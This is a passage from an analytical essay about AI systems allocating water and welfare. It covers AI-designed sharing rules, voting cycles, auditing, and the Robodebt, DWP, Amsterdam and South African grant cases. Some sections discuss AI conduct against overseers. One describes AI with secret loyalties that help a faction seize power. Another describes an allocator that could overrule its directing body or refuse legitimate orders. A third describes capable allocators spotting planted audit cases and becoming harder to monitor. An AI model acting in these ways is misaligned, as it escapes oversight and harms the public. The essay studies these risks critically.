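| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

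The last rule rewards the poorer players for giving all they had. But the richer player ends the round with 7.5 coins, fewer than the 10 she would have kept by contributing nothing. In the experiments, richer players held back coins under this rule when the others were much poorer, which left less for everyone.

To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how real people played and voted. An AI then tried out rules on these simulated players and adjusted the rules to win more votes. Its final rule resembled the last one in the table, except that it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins.

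About 2,500 new players then tried the AI's rule and one rival for ten rounds each and voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against shares in proportion to the coins each player contributed, and 54.5 percent against shares in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed. When the starting coins were most unequal, it got 47.4 percent against this last rival, too close to half to show a real preference.

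New players also preferred the AI's rule to the decisions of human referees, by 62.4 percent to 37.6. The researchers had trained the referees, 61 former players, for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote their decisions won. The referees gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

These votes are a poor guide for a nation, for two reasons. First, the richer player in the game could stop contributing. When the researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped paying in, everyone was worse off, and 57.2 percent of players preferred the original rule. The majority in this game therefore had to treat the minority reasonably well, but highlanders who depend on the region for water have nothing comparable to withhold.

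The second is that losing a vote mattered less than it would in most national elections. A rule's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's votes, so a player who lost by three to one still had a one-in-four chance of getting her way. The players, who were all in the United Kingdom or the United States, also had at most £8 at stake. They had tried both rules before voting, which a country can seldom do with rules for sharing its water. The results do show that an AI can find a rule that people prefer once they have experienced it, which would make it a useful source of proposals. Koster and colleagues say that they don't support "AI government", and that elected people should decide which policies to carry out.

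### A common pool and a rule people can understand

A follow-up study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the problem of managing a reservoir. A manager handed out resources from a pool of 200 units to four players. Whatever they returned grew by 40 percent and went back into the pool, which was capped at 200. The game ended if the pool ran out. This time the researchers trained the AI to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game, so nobody voted on its aim.

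With equal shares, players tended to take without returning, and only 5 percent of games reached the fortieth round with all four players still taking part. When shares were proportional to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under this rule, 60 percent of games lasted to the end, but none still had all four players. Under the AI's policy, 65 percent of games lasted to the end, and just over half of those still had all four. The policy produced a larger total than the other rules and much less inequality than the proportional rule. It cut off players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

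The researchers next wrote a simple rule that imitated this policy. A fraction w of the pool goes out in equal shares and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, where

w = (pool ÷ 200)²²

A full pool is therefore shared equally. At 190 units, only about 32 percent goes out in equal shares, and at 180, about 10 percent. In a first comparison, this rule produced about as much as the AI. A retrained AI later produced somewhat more, but the results were less equal. Players nonetheless considered the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again.

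The comparison somewhat favored the simple rule, because the researchers explained to players how it worked but told them only the AI's objective. Even so, it suggests a sensible way to divide the work. An AI could search for a good policy, people could turn it into a rule short enough to debate, and the directing body could adopt that rule, perhaps with a small loss of efficiency.

### When majorities contradict themselves

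Voting can also fail to produce an answer. Suppose three members of a water board rank three uses for a spare reservoir.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Homes | Farms | River |
| Ben | Farms | River | Homes |
| Chloe | River | Homes | Farms |

The board has no consistent ranking of uses to give the allocator, even though each member has one. Ana and Chloe prefer homes to farms, Ana and Ben prefer farms to the river, and Ben and Chloe prefer the river to homes, so each use loses to another by two votes to one.

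Whoever sets the order of the votes can have power over the result. If the board first chooses between homes and farms, homes win and then lose to the river. If it begins with farms and the river, farms win and then lose to homes. If it begins with the river and homes, the river wins and then loses to farms. An official who knows the members' preferences, or an AI that drafts the agenda, can produce any of the three results without changing anyone's mind.

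The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and Gabriel notes that Kenneth Arrow and others later proved more general results. Arrow's theorem covers methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If such a method respects unanimous preferences and compares each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, it must make one person a dictator.

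Cycles aren't inevitable. In a simulated tournament among many sharing rules, Koster and colleagues found one that none of the others could beat. A board can also avoid Arrow's result by considering how much people would gain or lose, which rankings leave out. Social welfare functions do this, but somebody has to measure the gains and losses and choose the function, and members may disagree about both.

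Winning a clear majority doesn't remove every objection to a plan either. If all 6 million city residents vote for plan A, it wins 60 percent of the vote and leaves a million highlanders at a welfare level of 20. The highlanders took part in a fair election, but they need as much water as before. If they had a claim to a decent minimum, they still have it, even though most voters were willing to ignore it.

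### Capturing the directing body

Even a well-chosen body can come under the control of people who would misuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways that AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves.

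People's ability to refuse or expose an order matters especially for essentials. A ruler who wants to cut off a hostile district's water currently needs engineers to close the valves and clerks to alter the records. Suppose the order needs 20 people and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is only 12 percent. People often follow one another, so the real chance may be much higher, but an allocator that obeys every order from the right account removes the obstacle.

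Secret loyalties would be harder to notice, because an allocator could follow the published aim for years and then favour one party's districts during a close election. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking models for secret loyalties, setting rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, and giving several parties access to powerful systems. A region could apply the same idea to the allocator's aims by requiring both the legislature and the agency to approve any change. This makes the aims harder to capture, because someone would have to control both bodies, but it also makes bad aims harder to correct.

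### Refusing an instruction

Some developers want the AI itself to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. The constitution asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. It suggests judging legitimacy by whether people gain and use power through processes widely recognised as fair, whether that power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether those who hold it act openly.

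A secret order to cut off an opposition district before an election fails all three tests, and an allocator should refuse it. The tests are less useful against unjust plans adopted by proper procedure. Plan A would pass every test if the legislature debated it in public, approved it by a majority and left the courts free to review it, but the highlanders would still be at 20. Protecting them requires a limit on what the directing body may order, such as a guaranteed minimum written into law.

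The law can also be a poor guide to whether an instruction is legitimate. A law might forbid supplying water to an unregistered settlement where children are ill. An instruction to supply it would then be unlawful, but hardly a seizure of power. A ruler might also pass a law that cancels elections and then give orders that comply with it. An allocator that checked only the law would get both cases wrong, while one that judged legitimacy for itself would have to make correct political judgments as well as correct decisions about water.

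Even an allocator that was rather good at recognising illegitimate instructions would wrongly refuse many legitimate ones. Suppose it receives 10,000 instructions a year, of which 10 are illegitimate. If it recognises 8 of those 10 and wrongly suspects 1 percent of the others, it will refuse about 108 instructions, and about 100 of those refusals will be mistakes. If refusals were final, officials would wrongly lose control of the water supply about twice a week. The allocator could instead send each refused instruction to a judge, who would have a manageable two cases a week and would see most of the illegitimate ones.

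The safest refusal is therefore a limited one, in which the allocator declines to carry out the order, says openly that it has done so, and leaves the decision to people with the authority to make it. It doesn't substitute its own order, lock officials out or secretly work against them. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows Claude to object and decline, but not to deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. If an allocator could overrule its directing body whenever it thought the body illegitimate, the allocator would hold the final authority, and anyone who could manipulate its judgement could use that authority.

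But refusing an order can also cause harm. If an allocator rejects tonight's schedule of power cuts and has no replacement, the whole grid may fail. The directing body needs to choose a fallback in advance, such as the last schedule it lawfully approved. The same fallback would help after a disputed election, when a president and a parliament might each claim the right to give orders. The allocator could keep to the existing plan and the guaranteed minimum until a court or a new vote settled the dispute, without having to decide who had won.

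## Auditing an allocating AI

An audit is an organised check of whether the allocator follows the aims its directing body set. Auditors have to look at the allocator's aim, data, predictions and decisions, and at what people received, because a system can pass at one stage and fail at another. The American health software predicted costs accurately but still passed over sick Black patients, because its designers had it predict costs rather than medical need.

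### Five checks and the access they need

| Stage | Question for the auditor | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Does the software pursue what the directing body decided? | Its target or formula, its instructions, and the law behind them |
| Data | Who is missing, and do the records reflect old suspicions? | The training records, and a way to find people who aren't in them |
| Predictions | How often are they wrong, and for whom? | Scores, true outcomes, and people's age, sex, ethnicity and so on |
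| Decisions | Would the answer change if only the applicant's nationality did? | A working copy of the system with its real instructions |
| Results | Who received what, and who should have received more? | A random sample of people, including those it refused |

An auditor can't fully check a system's predictions by investigating only the cases it flags. Suppose software flags 100 of 1,000 benefit claims and investigators find fraud in 40 of them. The auditor knows that 60 flags were wrong, but not whether the software missed 5 frauds or 50 among the other 900 claims. To estimate that number, investigators also have to check a random sample of the unflagged claims. Tests of a language model's decisions have a different weakness, because the model's priorities can shift with the task it is given.

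Auditors can check a system's results without knowing anything about its software. The British government's Department for Work and Pensions, which spent £311.2 billion on benefits and pensions in 2025–26, re-examines samples of claims each year to estimate how much it paid wrongly. It overpaid about 6 percent of spending on benefits other than the State Pension, according to the *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament. The office has declined to give the department's accounts a clean opinion for 38 years running. An audit of results can find errors whether a person or a machine made them, but it may not explain them and can't make anyone fix them.

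The audit also doesn't cover every shortfall. Claimants missed out on a further £3.7 billion because of their own mistakes, such as not reporting that a disability had got worse. The auditor leaves this sum out of its opinion on the accounts because nobody is legally entitled to the higher payment until they report the change. That is legally correct, but someone who needs more help and doesn't get it may still have an unmet moral claim. An allocator could therefore pass an audit of legality while many such people went without.

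### Who does the checking

An organisation's own auditors have the best access to the system but the most to lose from unfavourable findings. They may need the approval of the manager who bought the system, and that manager can decide what to publish.

A regulator can be harder to silence, especially if the law lets it demand documents. But it often learns how a system works from the agency that runs it, and a regulator that belongs to the same government may not want to embarrass that agency. Independent auditors have conflicts of interest too. A private firm hopes the agency will hire it again. Journalists and campaigners need findings that people will notice, and they usually have the least access.

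Even a well-protected auditor can depend on the organisation it audits for data. The National Audit Office's figures for fraud and error start from the department's own estimates, although it does challenge them. Since 2018–19 it has objected that the department blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits when the department's own records already show that income.

Different auditors can make up for each other's weaknesses. In Sweden, journalists reported in November 2024 that a model for detecting benefit fraud disproportionately singled out some groups, but they had no power to stop its use. The data protection authority intervened only after their report, in June 2025, and the social insurance agency then stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

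### The British welfare checks

People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, a loan to live on until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. A caseworker then reviews each one, and the department pays nothing until the caseworker decides. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), caseworkers don't see the risk score and the department mixes in some control cases, a sensible precaution against caseworkers assuming that every request they review is suspect.

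In February 2024 the department analysed the model's fairness and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what caseworkers then decided. It didn't examine race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. The department nonetheless concluded that there were no immediate concerns about discrimination, mainly because a human always makes the decision.

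The department published the conclusion in its annual report but withheld the results on the ground that they could help fraudsters. A legal charity, the Public Law Project, obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Officials had blacked out which groups the model referred more often, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. In January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked the department to share its findings. The department briefed the committee in private that June and published a new assessment, covering 2024–25, in July.

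The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives figures comparing how often the model referred each group's requests to caseworkers with how often caseworkers rejected those requests.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
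| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(A value of 1 means no difference between the groups.)

The model fails most clearly for people aged 55 to 65. Suppose it refers 10 of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers reject 5 of those. Under the published ratios, it would refer 28 of every 1,000 requests from the older group, and caseworkers would reject about 8. Payment would then be held up on about 20 legitimate requests per 1,000 from the older group, compared with 5 from the younger group.

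The results for nationality are less clear-cut because two measures of fairness conflict. A referral was about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. But most requests in both groups are honest, so an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely to be referred. A referral required honest applicants to find extra evidence and delayed them by a median of one day. That delay is a small harm to many people, but a serious one to someone who has asked for a loan because they can't buy food.

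An audit also needs to check how the department defines a "correct" referral. The department counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused the advance, so an honest applicant who couldn't find the right papers may be recorded as a successful catch. Developers then use those outcomes to retrain the model.

The department called its concerns "minimal", said it would retrain the model, and kept using it. It defends the model partly on the grounds that it finds fraud 2.9 times as often as a random sample would. But in three years the model led caseworkers to reject only about 7,000 requests, saving less than £5 million, the department told MPs, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The cost of building and running the model isn't public.

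Nobody can say whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. The department analyses a characteristic only if it has data for at least 70 percent of people, and too few of those referred had answered its optional equality questions. Age was therefore the only legally protected characteristic it could test. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department could ask a random sample of applicants for their ethnicity without requiring an answer, explain why, and keep the answers away from caseworkers. This would address a possible objection from the department that it shouldn't force people to state their ethnicity to get a loan.

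Secrecy may have hurt the department as well as claimants. The released copy of the 2024 analysis didn't show the direction of the disparities, so critics had to guess. The Public Law Project said the model discriminated against disabled people. But in the 2024–25 figures, people who reported an illness were about a third as likely as others to be referred. Illness isn't the same as disability, and the earlier year may have differed, but publishing the direction would have settled the question while revealing little to fraudsters.

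The IMA, the regulator that monitors the rights of European citizens who live in Britain under the Brexit agreements, has since examined the model too, visiting the department and seeing classified information. As IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains, it closed the case in August 2026, satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that these citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. A model that leaves out nationality can still refer foreigners more often, as the department's figures show. Perhaps European citizens fare better than other non-UK nationals, but the IMA can't publish the evidence. Its review also drew on the department's fairness assessment and transparency record, so it was not entirely independent.

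In 2026 the department also confirmed that it was testing machine learning for a much larger task, choosing which existing Universal Credit claims to review. Staff will still make the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, and the department says some of the selection criteria must stay secret. These reviews are more demanding than a check on an advance. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence and can have their payments suspended if they don't. In 2024–25 the department completed about 924,000 reviews using simpler selection rules and found errors in 20 percent, so roughly 740,000 of the claims were correct.

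It is hard to tell from the published figures whether AI would choose better. In a random sample of claims taken for the department's annual statistics, 24 percent had errors, a higher rate than in the targeted reviews. The department says the two aren't comparable, because the random sample counts errors as small as 10 pence. According to its equality analysis, targeting finds errors at a rate about 12 percentage points higher than random selection does. Auditors of the trial should ask for claims chosen by the model, by the old rules and at random, all reviewed by the same staff using the same definition of an error. The department already reviews some claims at random, so this wouldn't take much extra work.

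### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair system for identifying welfare applications that needed further investigation. To develop the system, called Smart Check, the city hired consultants, spoke to academics, tested repeatedly for bias and showed the design to a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of euros over about five years.

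Amsterdam chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The model used 15 facts about each application. Its score was largely the sum of a separate contribution from each fact, so staff could see which facts raised it. When the model wrongly flagged too many migrants in early tests, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. For example, if staff had marked 20 percent of migrants' applications for investigation and 10 percent of other people's, counting each marked migrant application as half a case would make the two rates nearly equal.

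According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023, with an employee checking every one it flagged. In the pilot, the model was still biased and did no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. The Digital Speaker reports that it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, whereas earlier it had wrongly flagged migrants and men more often. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from those in the old records. Political opposition was also growing, and the city abandoned the project in autumn 2024.

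Some conclude from this that a better model could have worked, and others that governments shouldn't score welfare applicants for suspicion at all. The trial still succeeded as an audit, because the city tested the system on a limited number of real cases before relying on it, compared it with the existing staff, and dropped it when it did no better. With tests on old data alone, the bias would have seemed under control.

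European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving the journalists the welfare applicants' data, a common obstacle to outside audits. The journalists instead wrote their tests as code, which city officials ran on the real records, and received only the totals. This method relies on officials to run the tests honestly and use complete data. If an agency is less cooperative, a court or a statistics office could hold the records and run the code instead.

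### One model or nine

Britain and Amsterdam both relied on staff to review what the software flagged. An allocator that makes millions of decisions would need more reviewers than any agency could employ, so some of them would probably be AI systems. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch* (Arslan, August 2026) tested whether AI reviewers help, using a simulation in which a language model gave out hospital beds after a disaster. Patients came in pairs with identical injuries, and the two differed only in one irrelevant detail, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. If only one of them got a bed, the difference had to come from that detail or from chance.

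In half the runs, one model assessed each patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. In the other half, nine copies of the model split the work, with four assessing patients, three allocating beds and two auditing. Arslan also varied how quickly patients arrived, how many beds there were and how many cases the auditors could review. The experiment covered 2,304 pairs.

Splitting the work among nine agents did not make the decisions noticeably fairer. The single model treated 6.9 percent of pairs unequally and the nine agents 6.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The separate auditors did object far more often, flagging between 7 and 62 percent of decisions depending on the policy, while the single model flagged well under 1 percent of its own decisions on each of the five policies it was supposed to follow.

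| | Auditors with enough time | Overloaded auditors | Overloaded, riskiest cases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outcomes reviewed | 100% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Bias caught, if reviewed | 81.6% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| Biased outcomes never caught | 18.4% | 43.8% | 20.8% |

The overloaded auditors reviewed fewer cases but were no worse at judging the ones they saw. Reviewing the riskiest cases first (refusals and decisions whose written reasons mentioned a protected trait) recovered most of the lost coverage without adding auditors.

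These percentages rest on few cases. The nine agents produced only 70 biased pairs, 32 of them when the auditors were overloaded, and the reordered queue had 24. The improvement in coverage is statistically significant, but the fall in uncaught bias isn't. Every agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and Arslan warns that bias varies a lot between models. The study also doesn't report a false alarm rate, which matters because an auditor could catch every biased decision simply by flagging everything.

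Sorting cases by risk could also backfire outside a simulation. If an allocator never records that nationality influenced it, reviewers will reach its biased decisions last. A city could guard against this by choosing most cases for review by risk and a fixed share at random.

### Auditors less capable than the allocator

An auditor who can't follow an allocator's reasoning can still check some of its work. A water authority could require the AI to cite the records and rule behind every refusal, and a clerk or a simple program could look them up. This works much less well for a judgement that cutting a farm's supply now will prevent a shortage in 2060, because nobody can look that up and the result will come too late to help.

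Another AI might be able to assess the allocator's judgement, but if it was trained on similar data, it may share the allocator's errors and so miss them. If 400 of the allocator's 1,000 wrongful refusals come from a misunderstanding that every system picked up in training, more AI auditors won't catch any of those 400.

Arslan's auditors were copies of the model they audited and still caught most of the bias they reviewed, so an auditor can be useful even if it shares the allocator's design. But the simulation tested a kind of error that people already know to look for. Auditors can measure other kinds of error by planting cases with known mistakes and seeing which ones every system misses. People can plant only mistakes they have thought of, though, and a capable allocator might recognise the planted cases and take more care over them. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How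 AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are becoming more difficult to oversee.

Giving an auditor separate information may matter more than using a separate model. Suppose an allocator cuts off 2,000 occupied homes out of a million because an outdated register lists them as empty. An auditing AI that relies on the same register will make the same mistake, however capable it is, but an inspector who visits one of those homes can see that people live there. If inspectors visited 1,500 of the million homes at random, they would find three of the wrongly cut-off homes on average and have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, without needing to understand how the allocator works. A single case might look like an isolated error, so the authority would then have to search its records for similar ones.

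### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Developers of such software must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Public bodies that use it must keep its logs, assign competent people to oversee it and, before first using it, assess its effect on people's fundamental rights.

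These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments have been in force since 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers access to essential services. High-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period. Britain has left the EU, so the Act wouldn't bind the Department for Work and Pensions, but a new Smart Check in Amsterdam would have to comply.

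The amendments may make audits for bias easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The British department lacked this kind of data.

For benefits software, the Act mostly relies on internal audit, in which the developer checks its own system against the requirements and declares that it complies. No outside body has to approve the system first, though regulators can investigate afterwards. An agency could also argue that the rules don't cover a model that only selects claims for review, because it doesn't decide who qualifies. That argument is weak, since the model's selections affect people's payments. The Act's exemption for software that detects financial fraud appears in its rule on credit scoring, not in the one on public benefits.

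The Act's coverage of water and power is less certain. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. That probably covers a program that prevents a pipe from bursting, but it might not cover one that decides which district loses its water, particularly if a private company runs it, even though those decisions could do people just as much harm.

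## Appeal, reversal and shutdown

An audit can find an allocator's errors, but someone still has to correct them. Suppose a water allocator cuts off a family because an old register lists their home as empty. An official can turn the family's water back on. The directing body can stop the allocator from relying on the register, which helps every family in the same position. Or it can switch the allocator off and ration water some other way.

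| Correction | Who should be able to trigger it | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one decision | The person affected, or someone acting for them | Hours for water or power, days for money | Staff time, and some help for people who don't qualify |
| Changing the rule | The directing body or a court, prompted by complaints or an audit | Weeks, with supply continuing meanwhile | Reopening past decisions, and possibly new errors |
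| Stopping or replacing the system | The directing body or a court, and engineers on duty in an emergency | Minutes to stop it, months to replace it | Worse allocation until a replacement is ready |

Correcting individual decisions can leave a bad rule in place. If the authority reconnects every family that complains, it can keep using the register against families that don't. Welfare systems in Australia and South Africa show how this happens. Neither used advanced AI, but both made decisions much faster than anyone could correct them.

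### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person appeared to owe money.

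This method, called income averaging, works only for people with steady pay. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The software calculates that she should have received only A$300 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and she gets a demand for A$2,600, even though she declared everything correctly and owes nothing. An expert who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, notes in Austaxpolicy that students were particularly exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

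People who received a letter had to disprove the debt or pay it. In extracts published by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission criticises the government for making people prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, which they had had no reason to expect. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* links the scheme to several suicides.

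The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government went on raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, despite many warnings. Tribunals rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling dealt with one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and keep using averaging. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, questioned the legality of averaging again in 2018, and officials deflected the office's questions.

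According to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*, the Royal Commission found that public servants had engaged "in behaviour designed to mislead and impede the Ombudsman" and that officials and ministers had knowingly persisted with the scheme. The warnings failed because the people who could end the scheme had promised that it would save money, and the Ombudsman relied on their officials for information. The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 government documents, but only after the scheme had ended.

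The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts. It paid about A$112 million in 2022, but the lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, citing new evidence about senior officials' conduct. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a new settlement worth another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people will share it, which comes to an average of A$3,800 each. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services says it expects payments to start before the end of 2026, seven years after the averaging stopped.

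The Independent reports total redress of about A$2.4 billion, but A$1.76 billion of that is refunds and cancelled debts, and only about A$590 million compensates people for what they went through. Holding individuals responsible has been just as slow. More than six years after the averaging stopped, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it (NACC, 2026).

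### South Africa's relief grant

In May 2020 South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. In the High Court judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) describes how software decides who gets it. The software looks for applicants in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checks how much money entered their bank accounts that month. Anyone who received more than R624 is refused the grant.

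The bank check counts money received as income, whatever it was for. If a man earns R300 and his sister sends him R400 to buy medicine for their mother, the software counts R700 of income and he loses the grant. The databases are often out of date, so someone who lost a job a year ago may still appear to have one. A 2021 study that the applicants cited in court estimated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

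The grant reached 16 million people at first but only 5.6 million by 2022, according to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley. About half of that fall came in April 2022, when approvals dropped to 5.6 million from 10.9 million in March. New regulations that month made applications online-only, lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and made the bank check decisive when records conflicted.

Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million that April, and the government approved about 69 percent of them in both months. The fall in approvals therefore came almost entirely from people not applying, rather than from the automated checks. The lower limit ruled some of them out, and others may have had no phone or internet access. An appeal process can't help people who don't apply, because they never receive a refusal.

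The appeal process also did little for people who were refused, because the rules barred them from submitting new evidence. The man in the example couldn't show that the R400 was for medicine. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the organisations that brought the case say that the databases wrongly exclude people 33 percent of the time and that 99 percent of appeals fail.

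In January 2025 Judge Twala ruled that the bank and database checks, the online-only applications and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. He held that only regular income should count, and ordered the government to produce a plan within four months to raise the grant and the income limit. He also found that the government was using the barriers to save money. The government accepted that more than 18.3 million people had too little to live on, but budgeted for 10.5 million.

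That March, Twala gave the government permission to appeal. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Treasury said the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. The grant agency's lawyer said that replacing automated with human processing for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". The applicants' lawyer answered that only the minority who can't apply online would need to apply in person. IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement from one of the organisations that sued, says the government has not carried out the order and is extending similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people.

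### When courts can correct a system

In both countries, courts succeeded where individual appeals couldn't because they ruled on the method itself. It helped that people didn't have to sue alone. Hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to contest a debt of A$4,000, but a class action combines thousands of such claims. In South Africa, organisations could sue in the public interest. The constitution there gives people who can't support themselves a right to social assistance, so the government had to justify excluding them.

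The main weakness was delay, and much of the delay depended on how hard the government contested each case. In June 2022 the Black Sash, a South African civil society organisation, challenged the new income limit of R350. The government settled, and by August the limit was R624. The wider case began in July 2023 and was still before the courts three years later. Someone wrongly refused the grant every month would have lost about R7,000 in the 19 months between Twala's ruling and the appeal hearing.

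A directing body can reduce this harm by deciding in advance what happens during a dispute. It could keep paying people who contest a refusal until someone has heard their case. If a third of the contested refusals are wrong, taxpayers fund three payments for each one that reaches someone who qualifies. Even if the other two do no good, the policy is worthwhile if R370 matters more than three times as much to someone who can't afford food as it does to the taxpayers. The case is stronger for water, because a family can't wait 19 months for it.

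### Why a human reviewer may not be a real check

Governments often defend automated systems by saying that a person can review the result. One problem with this defence is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence or one's own judgement. South Africa made this deference part of its regulations by letting the bank check override other records. In the Dutch childcare scandal, staff received high-scoring applications without being told why the scores were high, so they had little basis for disagreeing.

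A reviewer may also lack the power to change anything. If a third of South Africa's refusals were wrong, and people appealed at the same rate whether or not their refusal was correct, a working appeal system would overturn about 33 of every 100 refusals appealed. On the applicants' figures, the actual system overturned one. Even careful, independent reviewers could not have done much better while the rules stopped them from considering new evidence.

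Caseload also limits what reviewers can do. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of South Africa's 15 million cases every month, the agency would need more than 23,000 full-time staff. But a person only needs to check the cases of people who ask for a review. About 8.5 million people receive the grant, which leaves 6.5 million others on the system. If a tenth of those asked for a human review each month, about 1,000 staff could handle it. The worry about paralysis is therefore a weak argument against human appeals, though it is a good one against processing every application by hand.

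Human review can work under better conditions. British caseworkers who check requests for benefit advances don't see the model's risk score. They cleared a larger share of flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65 than from younger adults, so they evidently weren't just approving the model's flags. A directing body can test its reviewers by having a separate team recheck a random sample of refusals with full evidence. If that team finds 20 percent of refusals wrong and the reviewers overturn only 1 percent, the review is a formality.

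Reviewers also need to find out why a system decided as it did. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in an opinion piece on the United Arab Emirates' plans, describe algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho that cut some disabled people's home care by 20 to 50 percent. Even its creators could not fully explain the Arkansas system. Courts eventually stopped both systems, but some patients had already suffered avoidable medical complications.

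### Corrigibility

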